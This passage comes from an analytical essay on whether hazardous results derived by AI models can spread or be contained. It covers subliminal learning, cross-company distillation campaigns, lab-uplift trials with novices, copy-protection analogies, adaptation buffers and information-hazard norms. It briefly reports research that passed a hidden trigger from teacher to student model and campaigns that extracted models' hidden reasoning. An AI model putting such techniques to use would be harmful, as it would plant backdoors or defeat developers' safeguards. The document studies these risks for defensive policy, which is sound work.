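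The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a straight-line formula fitted to the examples. So the student had learned only a little about the rule, and it needed the teacher's probabilities to do so. A student trained on the text alone learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

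Text alone did improve a skill the student already had. A student trained on ordinary answers from a teacher that was very good at counting letters went from 27% to 44% accuracy at the same task, and to 60% in a more favourable set-up. A student with a different base model didn't improve. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a trigger through text alone, which Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues had failed to do, but this took 4.5 million number sequences and worked at most 17% of the time.

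Subliminal learning is therefore well established for behavioural traits, and researchers have now shown it for a few simple skills. These findings are not evidence that technical results pass unseen from one model to another. A student model can usefully be said to inherit part of a preference, but part of a technical result may be useless. For example, someone who wants the factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, gains little from a model that has become slightly more likely to write numbers in the eighties and nineties.

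### Distillation between companies

Companies also distil one another's models, often without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

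Other developers have made similar complaints. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had been trying since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. If such operations succeed, distillers can get the reasoning as well as the answers that customers see, although the reasoning is still text and not a table of probabilities.

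NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the broadest accusation. It says that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out months before either. The accusers also have commercial or political reasons to emphasise the problem. Still, several companies and the US government describe much the same practice, and Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

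The distillers seem to have wanted general skills. Anthropic lists reasoning, coding, data analysis and software tool use among their targets, but no hazardous science. Coding skill can still help with computer attacks, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained that model's predecessor, K3, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, K3 may have learned some of the skills used in hacking from Claude's answers before Moonshot removed security material from the later training.

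### From one conversation into another company's model

A hazardous result can spread by distillation only if a teacher model has derived it and written it in an answer. Another developer must then collect that answer and keep it in the training data for a student model, and the student must learn the result from it.

Models have already derived and written out new mathematical proofs and working attacks on software. The evidence is much weaker for biology, where Anthropic's five cases involved help with research rather than a finished hazardous result.

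Developers have also collected millions of answers, but mostly to their own prompts. A company that asks Claude to write software won't receive a result that Claude derived for a biologist. It might get that result by buying other people's conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this practice as harder to stop than direct campaigns. The conversations could come from resellers of access to Claude. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. It does not say whether the network's operators kept or sold those customers' conversations.

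Even if a developer collected the answer, a single conversation among 16 million would probably teach a student very little, for the same reason that a single web page would. The experiments with exam answers don't show otherwise, because the researchers put the knowledge into the teacher themselves and then trained the student on little except that teacher's outputs. There is no public example of a hazardous result passing from one company's model into another's.

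Someone could deliberately transfer a derived result by asking a teacher model to restate it hundreds of times and training a student model on the answers. But that person would already have the result in readable form and could share it much more easily as text.

Distilled skills are a more realistic problem for filtering. A developer might remove a subject from its pretraining data, then train the model on answers from a stronger, unfiltered teacher and so restore much of its ability to work out what was removed. Running the same filter over the teacher's answers would catch text that is openly about the subject, but not improvements in general reasoning, which are usually the reason for distilling the teacher.

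## What must a later user still find, check and learn to do?

The factors on the postcard cost their reader almost nothing to use, and the invented example of a thousand actors set the reuse cost r at $10 on the same assumption. Few real results are that convenient, because r has three parts:

r = cost of finding + cost of checking + cost of carrying out

Finding the result is usually the easiest step, because of publicity and search tools. How hard it is to check the result and learn to use it depends heavily on the kind of result.

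| Kind of result | How a later user checks it | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Try it once | Nothing |
| Working program | Run it on a test machine | Adapt it if the target runs different software |
| Design | Ask a specialist to calculate whether it would work, or build it | Obtain materials and learn to make the parts |
| Laboratory procedure | Carry it out | Obtain equipment and learn techniques that the text may not describe |

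The ranking is rough, because a password to a control system is useless to someone who can't operate the system, and some laboratory procedures are easy. But r generally rises down the table, from seconds to years. The value of r also sets the lower edge of the "Goldilocks zone" of people whom a release helps.

### Telling the true result from the false ones

Suppose 50 anonymous posts each describe a different way to make the same harmless dye, and only one of them works. Testing a procedure costs $2,000 and takes two weeks. Someone who tests them one at a time in random order will need 25.5 tests on average, which comes to $51,000 and about a year. If the posts contained passwords instead, trying all 50 would take a few minutes. Someone who can't run the test has one chance in 50 of picking the right procedure, so the posts have given them very little.

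A clumsy tester also learns less from a test. Suppose an expert and a novice each try a procedure that they think has a 50% chance of being genuine. The expert would botch a genuine procedure 10% of the time, and the novice 80% of the time. If the attempt fails, the expert should lower that estimate to 9%, but the novice should lower it only to 44%. The novice would need about ten failures in a row to learn as much as the expert learned from one.

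A model that knows the subject could help by ruling out implausible posts. If it cut the 50 procedures to 5 and kept the right one, a user would need three tests on average, costing $6,000. A user whose filtered model couldn't tell good chemistry from bad would still pay $51,000 on average. In the invented population, where about 12 times as many actors can pay after each tenfold fall in price, filtering would reduce the number who could afford the tests from about 520 of the 1,000 to about 52, even after the release.

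Unfortunately, one success can remove this obstacle too. The first person to find the procedure that works can post its number, and everyone who believes the post can skip the testing. People will believe it if it comes from a source they trust, such as a known laboratory or a member of their own group with a reputation to lose. That is one reason a scientific paper is more useful to a stranger than a forum post with the same content. If a result is easy to test, people don't need to trust its source. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day because they could check it with Lean, and they would have had equally good reason to accept it from an anonymous author.

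One person can therefore find and check a result for everyone else. Whether that person can also save others from having to learn how to carry it out depends on how much of the necessary skill people can write down.

### Copying the bomb

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied how weapons designers learn their trade. They contrast tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, with explicit knowledge, meaning "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols".

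MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), argued that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge far more than physicists expected. In the 1940s Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

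The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American design from the sketch, measurements and detailed description that Fuchs had supplied. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project, and the British bomb differed significantly from the American one. If time is a fair guide to effort, r was about as large as D for both countries.

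The Soviet case is only a partial guide, though, because much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, and no description of a bomb could have removed the need for that work. The four years therefore don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The Nth Country Experiment can't settle the matter, because it stopped at the design.

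MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the few dozen fully experienced American designers retired without training successors, much of their knowledge would be lost, and a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again. They found this hopeful. The designers they interviewed stressed that computer programs of up to a million lines had not replaced human judgement.

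### Weapons programmes that had the instructions

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case for biology in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in a set of scholarly reviews titled *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, describe the two kinds of tacit knowledge she distinguishes. People could put the first kind into words, but they usually notice it only when they work side by side. The second kind is too unconscious or too complex to put into words, and people learn it only through long collaboration. For example, one of the H5N1 bird flu experiments took ten years of preparation and four of research, but the published article was eight pages long.

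Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a Russian institute designed the Soviet anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory still needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the Russian designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years.

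Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI changes little here. A model's instructions only add explicit knowledge, and a user without training can't tell which instructions are wrong. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to the local water, reagents and equipment. Teams also hold knowledge that no single member has, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

These programmes are a demanding comparison, because Stepnogorsk had to manufacture a weapon that an army could use, and a small group with cruder aims could skip some of that work. The history is also old, and Eden, who admired the book, asked whether its argument would hold for newer gene-editing tools that are much easier to use. Nature (2014) reported that two British researchers, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, saw tacit knowledge in the life sciences spreading rather than dying out, as better communications turned it into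 explicit knowledge.

### Skills learned in weeks and skills learned in years

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a more direct reply in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use one term for everything from handling a pipette to the intuition of a veteran scientist. They separate the skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them:

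| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these is a serious barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse doesn't require it and that basic laboratory skill is common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer organisms, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training material is easy to find, and many protocols tolerate a fair amount of error.

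These figures show that many people can learn the basics, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory. Someone working in secret would have no teachers, and SecureBio's estimates are longer for people who learn alone.

The two sides differ less about learning times than their titles suggest. Stepnogorsk's three years of adaptation fit SecureBio's "months to years". They disagree about whether a dangerous outcome requires the slower skills. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because describing a route that avoids those skills would itself be hazardous. The answer probably differs from one hazard to another. For r, this means a later user needs a few months of practice if a result requires only basic technique, but might need most of a career if it requires expert judgement.

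### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models did very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models also raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for those with only the internet.

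The non-profit Active Site tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

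Participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. They had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. That difference is far too small to mean anything. Models seemed to help most with cell culture, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without. This gap fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions.

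Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but these aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence, because people who never start a task can't complete its later steps. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

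An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory compared novices with and without OpenAI's o1 model, but it had ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The participants in Active Site's trial who worked without models may be the most informative about reuse. The techniques they needed were standard and public, and the laboratory and materials were free, yet 71 of the 76 failed to complete the core tasks. That is good evidence that r is far from zero for a multi-step laboratory procedure. But the trial's 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four full-time weeks, which is at the short end of SecureBio's estimates. More than half of this group also learned from web pages and videos how to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single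 model.

### Where the novices went wrong

SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, along with the participants' lack of training.

In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 before doing any physical work. Of the 60 people in the group with models who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. That left 29 people who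 could have succeeded, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, since the people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench even with the right ones. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Still, choosing the pieces takes only reasoning about sequences, and the models frequently got it wrong. Like the reader with 50 posts, the novices couldn't tell good advice from bad without spending days on a test.

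Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. The trial's participants used o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available only towards the end. Those models are now well over a year old, so the trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do today, though it is more informative about how much skill a person needs when the available help is unreliable.

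### Agents and automated laboratories

Better models may also help with skills that take longer to learn. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes how GPT-5 improved a standard DNA assembly protocol over several rounds of lab experiments with the start-up Red Queen Bio. SecureBio expects people to need months or years to learn to adapt a protocol. But a competent laboratory tested GPT-5's suggestions, and a novice wouldn't have that help.

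Automation could replace some of the manual skill as well. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. Its users don't need to know how to pipette. But people built and configured AutoDNA, prepared its reagents and dealt with some of its breakdowns. The laboratory's staff therefore still supply the skill, and they can refuse a request. AutoDNA's demonstrations also involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells.

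Advances like these undermine the 2025 argument by O'Brien and colleagues that a filtered model with a search tool adds little because people can search for themselves. In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, withdrew that reasoning as too closely tied to the previous summer's chatbots. O'Brien can code and could look up anything in the documentation, but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock.

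The 2025 argument was about how much effort it takes to find a result. If a model mainly helps users put a result into practice, it can be very useful even to someone who has already read everything. Partly for this reason, O'Brien now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models.

O'Brien's experience doesn't show that a filtered agent would be as useful. The agents involved had learned programming as thoroughly as any model can, and code is easy to test. A comparable agent would be one that had never read about programming and had to work from whatever manuals its user supplied.

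### Whether a filtered model can troubleshoot

A model trained on no text about yeast can still repeat a bread recipe's instruction to let the dough rise for two hours. If the dough stays flat, finding the problem requires knowing that the yeast may be too old or the kitchen too cold, and the recipe may not mention either.

The open-book test, in which filtered models did well, covered only the equivalent of the two hours, in a single turn. O'Brien and colleagues also left out the fine-tuning that usually turns a model into an assistant, because their tests didn't require the model to hold a conversation or act as an agent. Nobody tested whether these models could help a user work out why an experiment had failed.

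Filtering probably affects what a model learns about some laboratory skills much more than others. It should have little effect on basic technique, because most text about pipetting or sterile work is harmless and stays in the training data unless an overly broad keyword list removes it. Filtering also makes no difference to know-how that nobody has written down, since that was never in the data.

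Filtering should have the greatest effect on fixes and warnings that specialists have written down but that are hard to find, which Jia and colleagues classify as "weak" tacit knowledge. An unfiltered model may have absorbed thousands of them from papers and forums, while a filtered model has to look them up and may not search for the right thing.

How much this raises r depends on how well the agent compensates. A capable agent can run dozens of searches whenever something fails, reason from the ordinary biology it learned, and use the results of each attempt to plan the next, as GPT-5 did with the assembly protocol. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve, and wants developers to look for methods that also stop an open model from reasoning about hazardous material in its prompt.

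Researchers could measure the difference by giving a filtered and an otherwise identical unfiltered model a search tool and the same harmless published procedure, then counting how many planted faults each one diagnoses. Material for such a test is starting to appear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw data, meant to reflect the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. The filtering experiments described so far included no such test, and small models that barely beat chance on multiple-choice questions would be poor subjects for one.

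Any gap such a test found would also tend to narrow after a release. People who get a procedure to work often post corrections, photographs and videos, as bakers do for bread recipes. These posts record some of what each person learned in a form that a filtered agent can find, so the next user has less to work out alone.

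## Can a released result be contained, and what is the delay before release worth?

Once someone posts a hazardous result, several organisations can still make it harder to find or use, but none controls every copy.

| Who acts | What they can do | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Website host | Delete the post | Copies on other sites and on people's own machines |
| Search engine | Stop listing the page | The page itself, for anyone who has its address |
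| Developer training a new model | Update the filter | Models it has already released |
| Provider of a hosted model | Block requests and answers about the result | Models that other people run |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Withdraw the files or offer a repaired version | Every copy already downloaded |

Providers of hosted models can do the most, because they still control the weights. A developer who has released the weights can only publish a repaired version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the repair works only if the people running the model choose to install it. Someone who wants help with a hazardous result has good reason to keep the old version.

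In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* adds that users put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites Microsoft had removed it from.

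Anyone who has a model's weights can paste the result into a prompt that nobody screens, even if the weights never contained the result. The largest models are a partial exception. Tse and colleagues note that running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so many users of a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro will rent access from a hosting company. That company can screen requests just as the developer of a closed model can. Such screening helps only until smaller models become good enough to work with the result.

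### When removal draws attention

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued to have an aerial photograph of her house removed from a website about the Californian coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times, twice by her lawyers. In the month after the suit became news, more than 420,000 people visited the site.

Removing a hazardous post can confirm that its contents work, which is worse than publicising it. In the earlier example, only one of the 50 posted dye procedures worked. If an authority demands the removal of just that one, everyone learns which procedure to try, and anyone who saved a copy no longer needs $51,000 worth of tests. Removing all 50 would reveal less about which one works.

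Sudden blocking can also teach people to get around blocks in general. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users installed VPNs, which route internet traffic through another country. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2017) found that people who learn to evade a sudden block also gain access to material the government censored long before. The Instagram users could now read Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

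Quieter measures give people less reason to learn how to get around them. The Open Technology Fund, which supports anti-censorship tools, describes how the Chinese government slows websites down, hides search results and deletes individual posts. A determined person can still find the information, but these measures have a large effect on what most people read. A host that finds a hazardous post should therefore probably remove it without announcement, while few people have seen it. The host may need an expert to recognise that the post is hazardous.

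### The darknet argument

Copy protection for films, music and software is the best-documented attempt to control information that is easy to copy. In 2002, four Microsoft researchers explained why they expected it to fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to home-copied discs and passwords sent by email. They made three assumptions:

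1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three hold, one unprotected copy can supply everyone, so the strength of the protection matters only to the first person who breaks it. People can also share the method of breaking it. Biddle and colleagues call a system "break once, break everywhere" if defeating one copy teaches someone how to defeat all the others. Their example is the encryption on DVDs. A program that removed it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop one.

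Biddle and colleagues thought protection could sometimes work, depending on how fast copies spread. Even sophisticated protection would achieve nothing if copies reached everyone instantly, but weak protection would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. Real networks fall in between. The researchers expected lawsuits to keep closing the large searchable services, as had happened to Napster. Sharing would then retreat to groups of friends, and a few enthusiasts who belonged to several groups would carry popular works from one to another.

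"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised companies to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost instead of adding more security. The music industry later largely adopted this approach. By 2009, Apple's online store was selling songs without copy protection, and cheap streaming services later gave many people a reason not to pirate music.

### Whether inconvenience still deters copying

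Three rounds of website blocking in Britain are a good test of whether inconvenience matters once copies are widely available. The films stayed online, and anyone with a VPN could get around the blocks. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all.

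Blocking only The Pirate Bay in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, although it was the most popular piracy site at the time. Its users went to other piracy sites or to VPN sites. But blocking 19 video sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014 reduced piracy, and the affected users visited paid streaming sites 7–12% more. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. Finding one is probably harder when dozens of sites are blocked, because users may not know any that still work.

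Deleting files seems to work better than removing links to them. Danaher and colleagues cite studies in which film sales rose after the closure of Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. When the German site kino.to closed, new sites soon replaced it, because it had only linked to files stored elsewhere.

Closing a single linking site can still have some effect. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users before and after police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most visited piracy site, in November 2015. Affected users made 20% more visits to similar piracy sites, but also 6% more visits to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were the least likely to switch to Netflix, probably because of the price. The study's research centre receives money from the American film industry's trade association,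 though the larger shift was to other piracy sites, a result that doesn't favour the industry.

Copy protection can also be worth having even if someone eventually breaks it. William Volckmann studied 86 computer games protected by Denuvo. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), a game lost about 20% of its revenue if it was cracked in the first week, 5% if it was cracked after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. By then a game has earned most of its money. heise online's *Games* reports Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could then remove the protection at minimal loss. But twelve weeks of protection may be getting hard to achieve. Techopedia describes a LEGO Batman game that crackers reportedly broke almost immediately after its launch in 2026.

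### Where hazardous results differ from films

Some of the differences favour filtering. Biddle and colleagues wrote about works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and explicitly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. Anyone who owns a copy of a film could leak it, but there may be only two people who know a hazardous result, or none. Their darknet also depends on everyone having a device that can play the copy, and no such device exists for a laboratory procedure, which a later user has to learn to carry out. Small groups of friends are good at supplying the most popular films and songs, but few people want a hazardous result, so it may circulate poorly without a public website.

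Other differences make containment harder. A film studio gains if blocking persuades one pirate in ten to pay, but containment of a hazardous result may fail if even one determined person gets it. Film pirates can also get much the same thing legally for a few dollars a month, whereas an attacker has no legal substitute. The British results therefore suggest that removal will deter curious or casual readers, but they provide little evidence about people prepared to spend weeks looking.

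The value of delay also differs. A game publisher needs only twelve weeks because sales fall on their own, but a hazardous result stays dangerous until somebody builds a defence against it. The value of delaying its release therefore depends heavily on what people do in the meantime.

### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that permanent restriction won't work, because any fixed level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

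Toner sees two good ways to lengthen the buffer: forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their spread for a limited time. Filtering an open-weight model provides that delay. Without filtering, the buffer may be short. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

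*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time. It divides measures into avoidance (preventing a harmful use), defence (stopping it from succeeding) and remedy (limiting the damage if it succeeds). Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so that thieves can't trust what they steal (remedy).

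Bernardi and colleagues also want developers to release models in stages, to give others time to prepare. The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its model GLM-5.3 this way. Selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights last.

Defenders can only prepare for what they can foresee, which limits how much a filter helps them. If nobody has derived a result yet, defenders may know the general subject but not the result itself. They can still build defences that work against many threats. Toner suggests several, including disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. But fixing a software flaw requires knowing what the flaw is, so in that case a filter that delays attackers is most useful if defenders have an unfiltered model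 and find the flaw first.

### Defences that exist and can spread

Delay is worth most when an effective solution is available and easy to distribute, two conditions taken from Shevlane and Dafoe's account of when publishing helps defenders. Software flaws often meet both. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines, so a few months' warning can be enough.

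Master-key locks meet only the first condition. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to give up the convenience of master keys and replace locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Delaying publication by a few months would have achieved little, though a decade might have been enough to replace many of the locks.

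Some hazards have no adequate defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give nuclear weapons as an example, and add that knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. They also mention HIV, which still has no vaccine more than forty years after its discovery. But drugs now treat HIV and prevent infection, so a defence that looks impossible may arrive after a few decades. A delay that ends before then is still worth having because it spares people harm in the meantime, but the danger afterwards is as great as before.

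Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI will be harder to defend against than software flaws, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For instance, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

### An example with a two-year defence

Suppose that a defence takes two years to build and distribute, and that filtering moves the expected release of a hazardous result from one year away to three. If these dates were exact and work on the defence began today, filtering would mean that the defence was ready a year before the release, instead of people being unprotected for a year after it.

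But three years is only an average. If the risk of a release is constant over time, as in the earlier waiting-time formula, the chance of a release within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the expected wait. The chance of a release within the two years that the defence needs is 86% without the filter and 49% with it. The filter helps a great deal, but the release still comes first about half the time.

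The table also shows how long people are unprotected on average, counting the cases where the defence is ready first as zero.

| Situation | Chance that the release comes first | Average time unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, defence starts now | 86% | 14 months |
| Filter, defence starts now | 49% | 6 months |
| Filter, defence starts in a year | 63% | 13 months |
| Filter, defence starts only after the release | 100% | 24 months |

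The third row assumes that work starts in a year, whether or not the release has happened. Starting a year late cancels nearly all of the filter's reduction in unprotected time. A filter could cause such a delay if its apparent success makes the defence seem less urgent. The figures are the same if defenders start immediately but need three years instead of two, which could happen if they have to use the filtered model themselves. Bernardi and colleagues warn that restricting what a model knows about virology may also hinder scientists trying to combat diseases.

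If nobody starts work on the defence until the release, people are unprotected for two years with or without the filter, which only delays the start of those two years. If nobody ever builds the defence, people stay unprotected indefinitely after the release.

It is hard to make an early release unlikely through stronger filtering alone, because the expected wait would have to be about 19 years to bring the chance of a release within two years below 10%. Building the defence in one year instead of two, with the same filter, would also help, cutting the chance that the release came first from 49% to 28%.

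Assuming a constant risk probably makes the filter look a little worse than it is. If derivation gets easier every year, the risk starts low and rises, so for the same three-year average, fewer releases happen in the first two years. But someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, which Toner gives as one reason a buffer could turn out too short.

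People may also fail to use the time they have. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They expect similar trouble with AI if too few people know about a risk, if the responsible organisations lack money or technical skill, or if countries fail to coordinate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to prepare society for harms from AI as uneven and largely untested.

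## What do information-hazard norms ask of those who derive, publish and train?

Whoever holds a hazardous result before its release has more control over it than anyone will afterwards. Most norms for handling such results come from biology and computer security, where researchers have argued about them for decades. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers a lot of useful knowledge, so calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

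### Details, ideas and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out how dangerous an already known fact could be.

The factors on the postcard, 83 and 97, are data. A remark that 8,051 is the one number in a long list worth factoring only draws attention to it. A hint to write 8,051 as the difference of two squares is an idea. Anyone who follows the hint finds on the first try that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and avoids 23 divisions. Leaving the details out of a paper therefore helps little if a skilled reader needs only the idea.

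Even the news that someone has succeeded can help the next person, because it shows that the result can be reached. Suppose there are ten possible routes to a result, each costing $100,000 to explore with a filtered model, and at most one of them works. Before anyone has succeeded, an actor puts the chance that any route works at only 20%. Exploring them one by one until one works or all have failed costs $910,000 on average. Only one in five such searches would succeed, so the average cost per success is $4.55 million.

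| What the next actor knows | Average cost per success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,550,000 |
| That someone succeeded | $550,000 |
| Which route worked | $100,000 |
| The full result | $10 |

News that someone has succeeded cuts the actor's effort to about an eighth, even if it reveals nothing about the method. The saving is this large only because success seemed unlikely beforehand. If the actor had already been certain that one of the routes worked, the news would have saved no effort.

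Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has tried this kind of announcement. Willis (2025) explains that within about a week of privately reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the product, its maker and the deadline for a fix, but gives no technical details. CyberScoop reports that Google insists this won't help attackers. That is plausible for software, because attackers already assume that any large program has undiscovered flaws. They would learn much more from an announcement that someone had achieved what most experts thought impossible.

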